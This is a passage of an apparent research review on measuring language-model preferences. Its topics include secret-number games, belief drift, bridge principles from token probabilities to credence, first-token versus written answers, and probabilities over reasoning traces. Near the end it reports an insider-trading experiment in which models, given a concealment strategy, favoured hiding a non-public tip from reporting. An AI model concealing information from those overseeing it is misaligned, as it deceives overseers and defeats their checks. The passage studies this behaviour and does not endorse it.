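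In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning model's internal activity to predict whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar intervention on rhyming couplets. In the larger Qwen 3 models tested (8 to 14 billion parameters), changing the internal features for a rhyme at the end of the first line changed the rhyme the model used in the second.

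These results support looking for preferences in the network rather than in the output. They are also consistent with Shkolnikov's argument, because in each case the context determines the choice, and every run with the same context would start from the same plan. The secret-number game is unusual because the model has to make a choice that the context leaves open.

### Shkolnikov's deferred-commitment experiment

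Shkolnikov uses *deferred commitment* to mean the error of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had made the choice earlier. To demonstrate this, he gave the two models from his equipment-log experiment ten two-digit numbers, indexed 0 to 9, and told them to choose one secretly. His program wrote the "DONE" and the answers to five yes-or-no questions. At six points in the conversation, he branched off to ask which option the model had chosen, and read the probabilities of the ten indices without sampling.

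| What the context contained | Later answers |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly, but no choice | Spread over the ten options |
| The statement "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" | About 99.9% of the answer probability on 8 |
| A choice that the model had sampled | The model favoured that choice in about 99% of branches |

When he asked for the number itself instead of its index, both models gave the right number in all 160 cases where the context stated a choice. So the models can recall a secret choice once it is in the context.

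In the third condition, the sampled choice seems to have caused the later preference, but it may instead have revealed one that already existed. Psychologists know this problem from the *free-choice paradigm*, in which people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall, as if choosing had changed the preference. Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the choice may only reveal a preference that the first rating had missed. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) takes up this problem.

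The effect in Shkolnikov's experiment is too large for this explanation. If the sampled choice changed nothing, the model would favour the same option in every branch, and that option would match the sampled one only as often as sampling had picked it. The match rate would be 10% with ten equally likely options, or 40% if the favoured option had a 40% share. A 99% match rate would require a model that already put 99% on one option, but these models' answers were spread out.

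Once a choice was in the context, the models also gave reasons for it, whichever number it was, so those reasons can't be what caused the choice. When Shkolnikov supplied a reason along with the number (that it was an even-numbered option), the models repeated that reason.

### Did a belief drift, or was there none?

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had interpreted the same game differently. They also told models to secretly choose one of ten options. After each of the guesser's questions, they copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the model for the index of its chosen option. They treated the probabilities of the ten indices as the model's "internal belief state" and counted a drift whenever the most probable index changed. When the options were numbers, GPT-4o's most probable index changed in 43% of turns, and nearly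 every model's changed at least once in almost every game. They concluded that the models' hidden goals shift during a conversation.

Shkolnikov replies that the probe shows only what the model favours after reading the probe. Without a chosen number, repeated probes gave him changing answers much like theirs, and with one in the context the drift fell to almost zero. (The questions in his game eventually left 8 as the only possible answer, so at the later probes a model could have inferred it. At the first probe, all ten options were still open.)

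Luo and colleagues still have a good case. They define the belief state as a distribution, so their measurements don't require the model to have picked a number. They ran the models without reasoning and at temperature zero, so sampling noise didn't affect the answers. They also used the same probe at every turn. Shkolnikov is right that the probe changes the context, but it adds the same words each time. The probe alone therefore can't explain why the answer is 3 after one question and 7 after the next, so the dialogue in between must have changed the distribution.

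They also made the distribution steadier by training Qwen 2.5 14B with a penalty for moving away from its first distribution. Its drift rate fell from 37% to 14% of turns, although the training didn't specify which number to keep. This suggests that drift measures a real property of the weights. The evidence is limited because the training used answers to the probe itself and the top index still changed at least once in 95% of games.

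The weak point in their account is the "original target" from which the belief is supposed to drift. It is just the top answer to the first probe, and the main conversation never contains it. If index 3 starts with 12% and index 7 with 11%, and the two figures then swap, Luo and colleagues count a drift, yet almost nothing has happened. They do have a better measure of the size of such shifts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

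$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_i P_t(i) \ln \frac{P_t(i)}{P_{t-1}(i)},$$

which is zero when the distribution stays the same and about 0.0009 for this swap. Their two measures often disagree. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its top option in 38% of turns when the options were named entities, with an average divergence of only 0.09. Seed-1.6 changed its top number in 17% of turns, but with a divergence of 0.99.

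A good player that hasn't chosen a secret number should also shift its probabilities to some extent. Once the answers have ruled out every number below fifty, the probability on those numbers should move to the remaining ones. So Luo and colleagues are right that the models' tendencies shift and that a user can't rely on an unstated goal, but they haven't shown that any model chose a target and then abandoned it. Shkolnikov's experiment makes it more likely that the models never had a target.

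### What this means for log-probabilities and for samples

If a model makes no choice specific to a run before a token is drawn, people who favour log-probabilities seem to be right on this point. Every run starts from the same state, so an accurate description of that state is the same whether the run goes on to output 3 or 7, and it can only give the probability of each.

But a model at "DONE" has no single distribution over secret numbers either. It has a distribution over next tokens for each question someone might ask, and these distributions can conflict. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, most models would have denied every number from 1 to 10, but would presumably have named one if asked to. A researcher who calls the answers to one of these questions "the model's distribution over numbers" is choosing which question counts. Shkolnikov found that wording matters too. An instruction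 to override all other instructions, like the one in Luo and colleagues' probe, changed the answers mainly when the context contained no choice.

The noise account leaves out the effect that a sampled answer can have on the model's later probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of ten options 10%, draws option 4, and afterwards gives it 99%. The log-probabilities at that point show a strong preference for 4, and in another run they might show an equally strong one for 7. Both readings are accurate, but neither preference existed before the draw that helped create it. A researcher who wants to know what the model favoured beforehand therefore has to read the log-probabilities before the model's first answer.

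The effect isn't limited to games. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes an experiment in which models answered a question, received advice and then answered again. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see the first one and 33.2% when they couldn't. The difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model. A single word in the middle of an answer may also change what follows. In an example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), a model asked for the current British head of state writes either "2021" or "2024" as the current year, which can lead to different names. However, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that models sometimes return to a preference they hold consistently after researchers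 have written the opposite one into their earlier replies.

### Is a preference that began with a draw the model's own?

Suppose someone can't decide between jobs in two cities, flips a coin and moves to Lyon. Ten years later, they wouldn't live anywhere else. Most people would say the preference for Lyon now belongs to that person, even though it began by chance, because it guides what the person does and the person would defend it. If an accidental origin disqualified a preference, many ordinary preferences, including most loyalties to football teams, wouldn't count.

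By that standard, a later preference still counts as the model's even though it followed a random draw. Random sampling selected option 4, but the network's weights produced the 99% that followed. With different weights, the earlier answer might not have affected the later one.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The person agreed to let the coin decide, and could have noticed their disappointment and ignored the result. A model can't reject a drawn token before it enters the context, although it can retract an answer later. Moving also changed the person, who would still prefer Lyon if someone asked them unexpectedly. Drawing option 4 doesn't change the model's weights, so in a new conversation each of the ten options is as likely as before. Any preference that results from the draw would therefore belong only to the model in that conversation.

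It is also doubtful that the secret-number game measures a preference. When the context records that the choice was 4, a model that answers "4" to "Which option did you choose?" may only be reading the record accurately. Shkolnikov's models were about as consistent with a number he had assigned as with one they had drawn.

The experiment on changed answers comes closer to showing commitment, since the models held on to an earlier answer more when it was presented as their own. There is also some evidence that models can check whether they meant to say something. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers insert an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply, the model usually says it didn't intend the word. But when the researchers also added the concept to Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity before the word appeared, the model became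 more likely to accept the word as intended. Adding the concept afterwards didn't have this effect.

A better test of the coin-flip comparison would have a model draw one of two options it rates about equally, such as two research topics, and then offer it a new choice where it has to give something up to keep the first topic. No question would refer back to the earlier answer. If the model gave up more to keep a topic it had drawn than one a researcher had assigned, it would look more like the person in Lyon.

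## When does the probability of a word measure a preference for a thing?

Reading the log-probabilities before the model's first answer keeps the effects of random sampling out of the measurement. But the network assigns these probabilities to tokens, while a preference concerns outcomes, such as having tea or having coffee. To infer a preference from them, a researcher needs a *bridge principle*, a rule for translating probabilities of words into beliefs or preferences about things.

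Suppose a researcher asks a model which drink it would choose, and the model can give only four complete answers:

| Complete answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Coffee" | 0.35 |
| "Tea" | 0.25 |
| "I'd pick tea" | 0.15 |
| "I can't choose" | 0.25 |

Tea is the more likely choice, even though "Coffee" is the most likely string, because the two answers that pick tea have a total probability of 0.40. Excluding refusals, tea gets 53% and coffee 47%.

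Many researchers read only the first token. If they compare only "Coffee" and "Tea" there, coffee leads by 58% to 42%. Greedy decoding gives a third result, the refusal, because the most likely first token is "I", with probability 0.40, and the refusal is the more likely continuation. So the same model favours coffee, tea or neither, depending on how someone reads its probabilities.

A one-word answer can also be the start of a longer one. When a model picks a number, "1" may be the whole answer or the beginning of "14". *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, accounts for this by multiplying the probability of the word by the probability that the model then stops. If "1" has a probability of 0.20 as a first token and the model stops there 30% of the time, the complete answer "1" has a probability of 0.06.

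### From "yes" to a degree of belief

Philosophers have worked on this gap mainly for belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) try to define a model's *credence* in a statement, which is its degree of belief from 0 to 1. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is the statement, and start from the probability of "yes", reasoning that a model more confident in a statement should be more likely to agree with it.

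This figure is too low, because a model can also agree by answering "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all such answers, which gives the assent probability $as(p)$, and do the same for denials, which gives $ds(p)$. The model may also avoid the question, so they compare assent only with dissent:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

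In practice, they suggest counting only "yes" and "no". They decided against forcing the model to use those two words because that would change the prompt or the model they were trying to measure.

Keeling and Street go through much the same steps as three candidate bridge principles, and reject all three. Take their question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and suppose the model's replies have these probabilities:

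| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.20 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.05 |
| "Probably" | 0.60 |
| Unrelated words | 0.05 |

The *simple* principle equates credence with the probability of "Yes", here 20%. Keeling and Street object that this is arbitrary, because "Sure" expresses the same answer. The *additive* principle adds the probabilities of both words and gives 30%. But denial gets only 5%, so the two credences add up to 35%, when they should add up to 100% because the claim is either true or false. The *normalised* principle divides the probability of affirming by the total for affirming and denying, as Hofweber and colleagues do, and gives 86%.

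The normalised principle leaves out unrelated words because they express no attitude towards the statement. "Probably" does express one, so Keeling and Street argue that there is no good reason for the principle to ignore it. In this example, the principle ignores the most likely reply. But including "probably" is hard, because the word expresses a degree of confidence and also has a probability. There is no obvious way to combine a 20% chance of saying "Yes" and a 60% chance of saying "Probably" into one number.

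Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers because they want to test whether a model's hedges match its confidence. That test would be circular if the hedges had helped define the confidence. This is a good reason to measure the two separately, but it doesn't show that the remaining "yes" and "no" answers measure confidence correctly, especially when they make up a small part of the distribution.

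Keeling and Street's last objection is that a model may give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" This objection would apply even to a principle that handled every reply. A principle that relies on one wording therefore needs a reason for choosing that wording. Averaging over many wordings is an option, but Keeling and Street think it would need its own justification.

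### Which of these objections apply to preferences?

The objection about synonyms applies in full, as the tea example shows. The objection about wording does too, because "Which would you pick?" may produce different probabilities from "Which do you prefer?", even though both questions seem to be about the same two drinks.

Hedges cause less trouble if we only want to know what the model chooses. A customer who says "I'll probably have tea" gets tea, so we can count that answer as a choice of tea. Hedges are more of a problem when a researcher wants to know how strong the preference is. A model might give "Tea, but only just" a probability of 90%, which could be mistaken for a strong preference even though the answer expresses a weak one.

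Refusals are a bigger problem for measuring preferences than for measuring beliefs. A statement is true or false whether or not the model answers, so leaving out refusals seems harmless when we estimate credence. But a model can prefer not to choose, for example when a prompt asks which of two people should die. "Either is fine" is also a proper answer to a question about drinks, and the yes-or-no formula has no term for it. The 53% figure for tea measures only how often the model picks tea when it picks something.

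Hofweber and colleagues accept that their formula covers only *revealed* belief and would fail for a model that can lie. Whether this limit matters for preference depends on the test. If the model receives the option it names, a false answer gets it an option it prefers less, so we can treat the answer as its choice. But most published tests offer hypothetical choices, and in those the model could misreport a preference as easily as a belief.

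Unlike preference, credence runs from 0 to 1, as probability does, so equating credence with probability at least makes sense. A 53% chance of choosing tea is not a preference of strength 0.53. Converting that chance into a strength requires something like the assumption about random shocks in random utility theory.

The other advantage is that researchers can check credences against the facts. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, which scores credences by their squared distance from the truth. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its denial has a total error of $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.50 in either case, so the incoherent pair always scores worse. When a model chooses between tea and coffee, there is no fact to compare the choice with. Researchers can still test whether its choices are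 consistent, but they can't score a single preference as accurate or inaccurate.

### Describing what people write, or giving the best answer

Keeling and Street take the probabilities as given and ask how to translate them. Wagner and Abend argue that the probabilities mean different things depending on what the model is doing. In *distribution estimation*, a model learns how often each continuation occurs, while in *response prediction* it returns the single best answer to a question.

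They illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a story about the coin should write "heads" as often as such stories do, which may be more than 60% because writers have their own habits. A model that has to predict the toss should do something else. If it says "heads" with probability $q$, it is right with probability

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

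which is highest at $q = 1$. Always saying "heads" is right 60% of the time, while saying it 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. The best predictor therefore puts all its probability on "heads" without being at all certain that the coin will land that way.

Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers shouldn't read token log-probabilities as probabilities of events. They think that what many studies call overconfidence is a confusion between the two. They argue that a model should instead state the probability in its answer, which they call *second-order prediction*. In the 2026 ICML abstract of *Position: Express Your Doubts*, they describe this as the "only" theoretically sound method, but in their preprint they also count a separately trained estimator as theoretically sound. They concede that the percentages models state are often inaccurate, but think better training could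 correct this.

Their subject is facts about the world, and a preference between drinks isn't a prediction. The distinction still matters, because companies train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. In the standard version of this training, a form of reinforcement learning, the developer also penalises the model for moving away from its base model. The best solution, as *Verbalized Sampling*, an anonymous conference submission, sets it out, is

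$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives "Tea" and "Coffee" equal probability, and the reward for "Tea" is higher by 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives "Tea" a probability of 73%. If $\beta$ is 0.02, it gives "Tea" 99.3%. The raters' opinion is the same in both cases, so the probability depends on a number the developer picked. Someone who reads the logits can choose a new temperature, but the weights were already trained with the developer's $\beta$.

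The rewards may also reflect something other than the quality of the answer. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the people who rate answers tend to favour typical, familiar text. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, each pair replying to the same prompt and rated equally correct. Raters found the answer that a base model considered likelier more helpful on average, and this held with two different base models. If we write this taste as an extra reward of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, then among answers that are otherwise equally good the solution becomes

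$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Since $\gamma$ is greater than 1, training concentrates probability on responses that were already likely under the base model. In one illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same pun about getting mugged each time.

The narrowing can change which drink the model chooses most often. Suppose the probabilities of the four answers about drinks are the base model's, the answers are equally good, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so that $\gamma$ is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives coffee 45%, tea 31% and the refusal 23%. The model chose tea more often than coffee before training and chooses coffee more often afterwards, although no rater preferred coffee to tea. Coffee gained because its probability was concentrated in one familiar wording.

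Some of what *Verbalized Sampling* counts as a preference for typical text may be a preference for clear writing, since two equally correct answers can differ in how well they read. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied, as well as less varied, than the text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that training on example answers can correct both errors. It acknowledges that training on people's ratings has tended to reduce variety.

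### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Trained chatbots also rarely begin with the bare answer. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters in six models that are now old. They gave each model 414 opinion questions from American surveys, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. They then compared the option letter that had the highest log-probability at the first token with the option that the model chose in its written reply, under greedy decoding.

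The two readings disagreed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in 13% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the disagreement. The smallest model refused to answer about half the questions, but its letter probabilities could still be read as an opinion. Many other mismatches did not involve refusals. Stricter instructions to begin with a letter reduced the disagreement in most models but did not eliminate it.

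Overall scores can hide such disagreements. On a test of general knowledge, one Mistral model's text answers differed from its first-token answers on 15% of questions, yet its accuracy was 52.0% by the text and 51.2% by the first token. A survey of a model's opinions could likewise give similar overall results by either method while the individual answers differed.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons the most likely first token may not show which option a model would choose. The token may not be an option label, like "I" in "I believe the answer is A", or it may only look like one, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C". The paper's remedy is to begin the model's reply with a phrase such as "my answer is:" and read the next token.

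Prefilling raised the average accuracy of all eight models tested, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B improved most, going from 33.9% to 72.1% on the general-knowledge test, although instructing it in the prompt had already brought it to 70.2%. Prefilling sometimes lowered accuracy on individual tests, as when an older Gemma model fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a set of moral stories.

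Newer models still have the problem in some prompts. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, worked mainly with Qwen3 models, released in 2025. In their prompt, they quoted a reading-comprehension question that ended with a request to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked how many out of 100 readers would get the question right if they saw only a short note about the text. The allowed replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

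The models answered the quoted question first. For three Qwen3 models, the most likely first token was a letter on at least 95% of the items. For the smallest of the three, the median combined probability of the five permitted numbers was about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. This error is easy to miss because a program that reads only those five probabilities and rescales them to total 100% still returns a normal-looking forecast.

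Guo and colleagues tested whether the forecasts contained any information by comparing them with whether a reader model answered correctly. Their measure equals 0.5 when a score ranks right and wrong answers no better than chance, and the forecasts averaged 0.49. When the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", nearly all the probability moved to the permitted numbers, and the average rose to 0.62. Even then, a constant forecast of 50% would have had a slightly smaller squared error.

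The ratio between the permitted answers can be useful even when their probabilities are low. Guo and colleagues also tested a widely used program that measures confidence by the probability of "True". In the Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together had almost no probability at the position the program reads. Their ratio still separated right from wrong answers fairly well on one set of questions (a score of 0.86) and less well on another (0.66). The researchers could tell whether the ratio was useful only because the questions had correct answers. A preference has no correct answer, so the nearest substitute is to check whether the ratio predicts what the model picks when it answers freely.

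Models also vary widely in how much probability they give the permitted answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that when models chose a number from a range of 30, the probability of replying with just a valid number ran from 0.21 to nearly 1, even after the study excluded the worst cases. One Mistral model stayed below 0.0001.

A high probability for one opening word may also have little to do with the answer's content. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment with Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics problems. The trained version gave its favourite first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth choice about 0.0000003. When the researchers forced it to start with each of these tokens, it solved nearly the same share of problems. The first token had more effect on the base version's accuracy, which fell from 70% with the first choice to 55% with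 the twentieth, even though that version spread its probability more evenly.

### Evidence that log-probabilities can beat asking

In research on grammar and common sense, reading the log-probabilities of ordinary sentences has often worked better than asking the model a question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. To test grammar with log-probabilities, they checked whether "Every child has studied" was more probable than "Every child have studied". To test it by prompting, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was better English. Reading the log-probabilities did better in nearly all comparisons.

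Hu and Levy suggest that a model's string probabilities show its *competence*, what it has learned, while its replies to prompts show only its *performance*. A model can have learned a rule and still fail to apply it when asked about it. If the same applies to preferences, an inconsistent reply to "Which do you prefer?" wouldn't prove that the model lacks a stable preference.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found a similar pattern for plausibility. They tested base and instruction-trained versions of three 7-billion-parameter models on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The more plausible sentence had the higher log-probability in 71% to 82% of the pairs where both participants were people, and in 91% to 97% of the easier pairs. When prompted instead, two of the three models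 did no better than chance.

The third model, Mistral, was an exception. Its instruction-trained version got 84% of the harder pairs right with the best prompt, compared with 73% by log-probability. With a different prompt about the same sentences, it got only 50%, which is chance. Prompting can thus be the better method, but this depends on the model and the prompt.

Both studies compare the probability of a sentence with the probability of a reply about it, so neither shows that log-probabilities are better than samples. When Hu and Levy asked which of two sentences was better, they compared the log-probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", and Kauf and colleagues did the same for most of their prompts.

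Wagner and Abend think Hu and Levy misinterpreted the gap. Hu and Levy assumed that a perfect model would give "are" the same probability after "The keys to the cabinet" as after a question asking which word is most likely to come next. Wagner and Abend reply that continuing the sentence is distribution estimation, while answering the question is response prediction. A model should therefore give "are" a probability that matches how often it follows the phrase in the first case, and a probability close to 100% in the second.

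The criticism is right about the size of the probabilities, but it doesn't explain the errors. If the most probable word goes from 70% to 100%, it is still the most probable word. A model that ranks the grammatical sentence first when it scores the text, but the ungrammatical one first when asked, gets the question wrong by either standard. The criticism therefore weakens Hu and Levy's results for pairs of sentences less than their results for the probabilities of single words.

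The success of direct log-probabilities in these studies may not extend to preferences. The studies tested grammar and plausibility, which a model can learn from text because people mostly write grammatical sentences about plausible events. Even plausibility is only loosely linked to what people write, because writers leave out the obvious. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because few writers bother to say that a banana is yellow. If "I'd like a coffee" is a more probable sentence than "I'd like a tea", the most likely reason is that more people write it.

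Using the same words in both sentences, as the nanny sentences do, would remove some of this problem, because a common word can't favour either one. For example, a researcher could compare "I'd give up tea for coffee" with "I'd give up coffee for tea". The result would no longer depend on which drink people mention more often, but it could still depend on which exchange they write about more often.

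### Letters, positions and judges

Making a model choose between letters solves the problem of synonyms, but models can favour a letter or a position regardless of the option attached to it. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability in both orders of the same list. The poor label-invariance scores in the portfolio experiment show that much newer models can have the same bias.

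An example in the prompt can bias a model toward one letter. In one prompt, Wang and colleagues showed the format with a dummy question whose answer was "C". With that prompt, "C" was the largest Llama 2 model's most likely letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a different instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. For five of the six models, written answers were also more consistent than first tokens when the options were reordered. Part of that consistency may come from refusals, since a model that always refuses gives the same answer in every order.

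Swapping the options and averaging the logit gaps, as in the portfolio experiment, cancels any constant bonus the model gives a label. Averaging the probabilities instead can give a different figure. Suppose a model gives A 90% when A is tea and 80% when A is coffee. Tea then gets 90% in one order and 20% in the other. Averaging the logit gaps gives tea 60%, while averaging the probabilities gives it 55%. Both methods show a slight lean towards tea, which greedy decoding would hide because it would return A in both orders.

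A model answering in free text can't favour an option letter, but a person or a program has to sort its answers by meaning. Simple rules do this badly. When Wang and colleagues used string matching to find the answer, they classified only 55% of the written replies correctly. A language model classified 35% correctly without examples and 72% with four examples. Training the same model on 80 hand-labelled replies raised its accuracy to 96%, and training it on 1,000 raised it to 99%.

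Guo and colleagues found the same thing with newer judges. In one test, they changed the instruction in the quoted question to a request for a translation. A rule that checked the opening word found no translations from any of seven models, but the language model Grok 4.6, which read the whole replies, found translations from six of them, at rates from 22% to 97%. Two judges from other companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, agreed with Grok on about 98% of all replies in the experiment. Human labellers were unanimous on 99 of a separate sample of 100 replies, and Grok agreed with them on all 99.

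So good judges exist, but they too have to apply a bridge principle. Someone must tell the judge whether "Tea, I suppose" counts as tea, and whether "I can't choose" is a missing answer or a third option. Small errors matter when the choice is close. In 100 samples from the model in the drinks example, about 40 pick tea and 35 pick coffee. If the judge mistakes one in five tea answers for a refusal, the count becomes 32 for tea and 35 for coffee, and the researcher reports that the model prefers coffee.

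## What changes when the model reasons or acts over many steps?

The model in the drinks example answered immediately, so four rows were enough to show its whole distribution. Many current models first write out their reasoning, sometimes in thousands of tokens, and agents also call tools and read the results before deciding. The probability of an answer then depends on everything the model might write before it.

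### An answer that is 60% likely and never looks it

Suppose a model has to choose between A and B, and its reasoning can go only two ways. It takes the first path 60% of the time and then answers A with a probability of 99%. It takes the second path 40% of the time and then answers A with a probability of 2%. The marginal answer probability of A is

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.602.$$

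A researcher who lets the model reason once and then measures the probability of A will get either 99% or 2%. Each number is correct given the reasoning that came before it, but neither is close to how often the model answers A over many runs.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the general sum over trajectories for a question $x$ with the reasoning trace $z$ kept separate from the answer $a$:

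$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(a \mid x, z),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the probabilities the network computes. This differs from the probability of $a$ when the model has to answer without reasoning, which could be 30% in the example, or anything else.

A real model has too many possible traces to add up the probabilities of them all. The survey *Why Reasoning Matters?* (2025) describes the usual shortcut as sampling one trace to represent them all. This gives an answer but doesn't show how often the model would have reached the other one.

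A better estimate comes from sampling $K$ traces and averaging the answer's probability after each:

$$P(a \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi(a \mid x, z_i)$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses an average of this kind, which requires both sampled traces and the computed probability of the answer given each trace. If six of ten runs take the first path, the average is 60.2%. Counting the final answers would work almost as well here, since nearly all the uncertainty is about which path the model takes.

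Counting one final answer per trace can't show whether the model reached a firm conclusion. Suppose a second model gives A 60% after either path. Its marginal and its record of final answers would be almost the same as the first model's, even though only the first model reaches a firm conclusion each time. To tell them apart, a researcher has to read the answer's probability at the end of each trace or sample several answers from the same trace.

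The marginal also depends on the decoding rule. If the two paths diverge at a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises A's marginal from 60% to 69%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out more generally that deterministic decoding follows one path and discards the others, however probable they are.

Favouring likely texts can also give a different result from favouring likely answers. Suppose three reasoning traces lead to A, each with a probability of 20%, and one leads to B with a probability of 40%. Power sampling with a power of 2 squares the probability of each complete text and rescales the results to sum to 100%, which gives B 57%. *Marginal sharpening* adds up the probabilities of the traces for each answer before squaring, which gives A 69%. The second method seems better suited to measuring preferences, because a model doesn't favour A any less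 when it can reach A in three ways.

### When the reasoning already contains the answer

Shkolnikov ran into the problem with readings taken after reasoning in another of his insider-trading experiments, which tested whether models would work out for themselves that they should conceal a tip. One version of the prompt gave the trading system the objective of preserving its gains and said that any report naming a non-public source would reverse the trade. Another version added the strategy of describing the trade as the result of public analysis and leaving out where the information came from. When he read the answer straight from the logits, adding the strategy raised the share of probability on concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

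In a second condition, Shkolnikov let the models write up to 768 tokens of reasoning about the question before he scored the same answers. In about 87% of cases, the reasoning already stated the eventual answer. Once the text says that the answer is no, "No" gets nearly all the probability, much as a secret number did once it was in the context. In those cases the score mainly showed whether the model would repeat itself, so Shkolnikov says that the measurement partly captured self-consistency.

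The average of such readings over many trajectories still estimates the marginal. But logits appealed to Shkolnikov because they come before the draw, and these come after sampling has already picked a conclusion. They mostly reflect that conclusion, so averaging them is close to counting sampled answers.

He fixed this by cutting each trajectory just before the first sentence that committed to an answer and scoring the answers from there. The gap between the two prompts was then about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen, far above the 5-point limit he had set for treating two conditions as equivalent. So the effect of supplying the strategy doesn't come only from models repeating themselves. This evidence is somewhat weaker than that from his other experiments, because he didn't preregister this one and settled the analysis rules after he had begun collecting data.

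Cutting the text also changes the measured probability to that of an answer given when the model is interrupted at that point. A model might say "No" 70% of the time when interrupted, yet conclude "No" in 95% of the runs that continue from there. Researchers can use the probability at the interruption to study how far the considerations so far have moved the model, but they need to let the runs finish to find out what answers users will get.

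### Nearly certain at each step, varied over a hundred

The probabilities at a single step can mislead even when the model writes no reasoning. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a target distribution and asked each for a long list of numbers that followed it. One target was uneven, with 2 at 70% and 1, 3 and 4 at 10% each. The other was nearly flat, with 4 at 20% and eight other digits at 10% each. The researchers recorded the models' probabilities before every number, at temperature 1.

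Four of the models, including Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, generally put more than 90% on a single number at each step, and which number it was kept changing. Gu and colleagues call these *D-models*, for "deterministic". The other four, including Mistral Small and GPT-4o, are *E-models*, for "exploratory". Their probabilities stayed closer to the target throughout. (All eight are now old.) The table shows the average distance from the target per option, first at single steps and then in the finished lists:

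| Target | Models | Distance at each step | Distance in the finished list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | D-models | 0.173 | 0.024 |
| Nearly flat | E-models | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| Uneven | D-models | 0.179 | 0.113 |
| Uneven | E-models | 0.101 | 0.082 |

With the nearly flat target, a model that put all its probability on one number at every step would be about 0.20 from the target. The D-models' individual steps were close to that distance, yet their finished lists matched the target slightly better than the E-models' lists did. The D-models did much worse with the uneven target. Qwen 2.5's lists were an average of 0.159 from it, slightly farther than a list containing only 2s, which would be 0.15 away. So a model's long-run output can match a target even when its individual steps don't, but it doesn't always.

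A model that has to split 100 donations evenly between two charities might assign 99% probability to the first charity at one step and 99% to the second at the next. Either probability alone looks like a strong preference, but the finished list shows none. The list can also mislead, because if the first charity has 99% probability at the opening step, nearly all fresh sessions that stop after one donation will choose it. How often a model picks an option within a run can therefore differ from how often it does so across runs, and researchers who refer to "the model's long-run behaviour" could mean either.

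The computed probabilities and the outputs are consistent here. When Gu and colleagues averaged the probabilities over all the steps, the averages were within about 0.04 per option of the frequencies in the finished list for every model. The two should be close, because the expected number of 2s in a list is the sum of the probabilities of 2 at each step.

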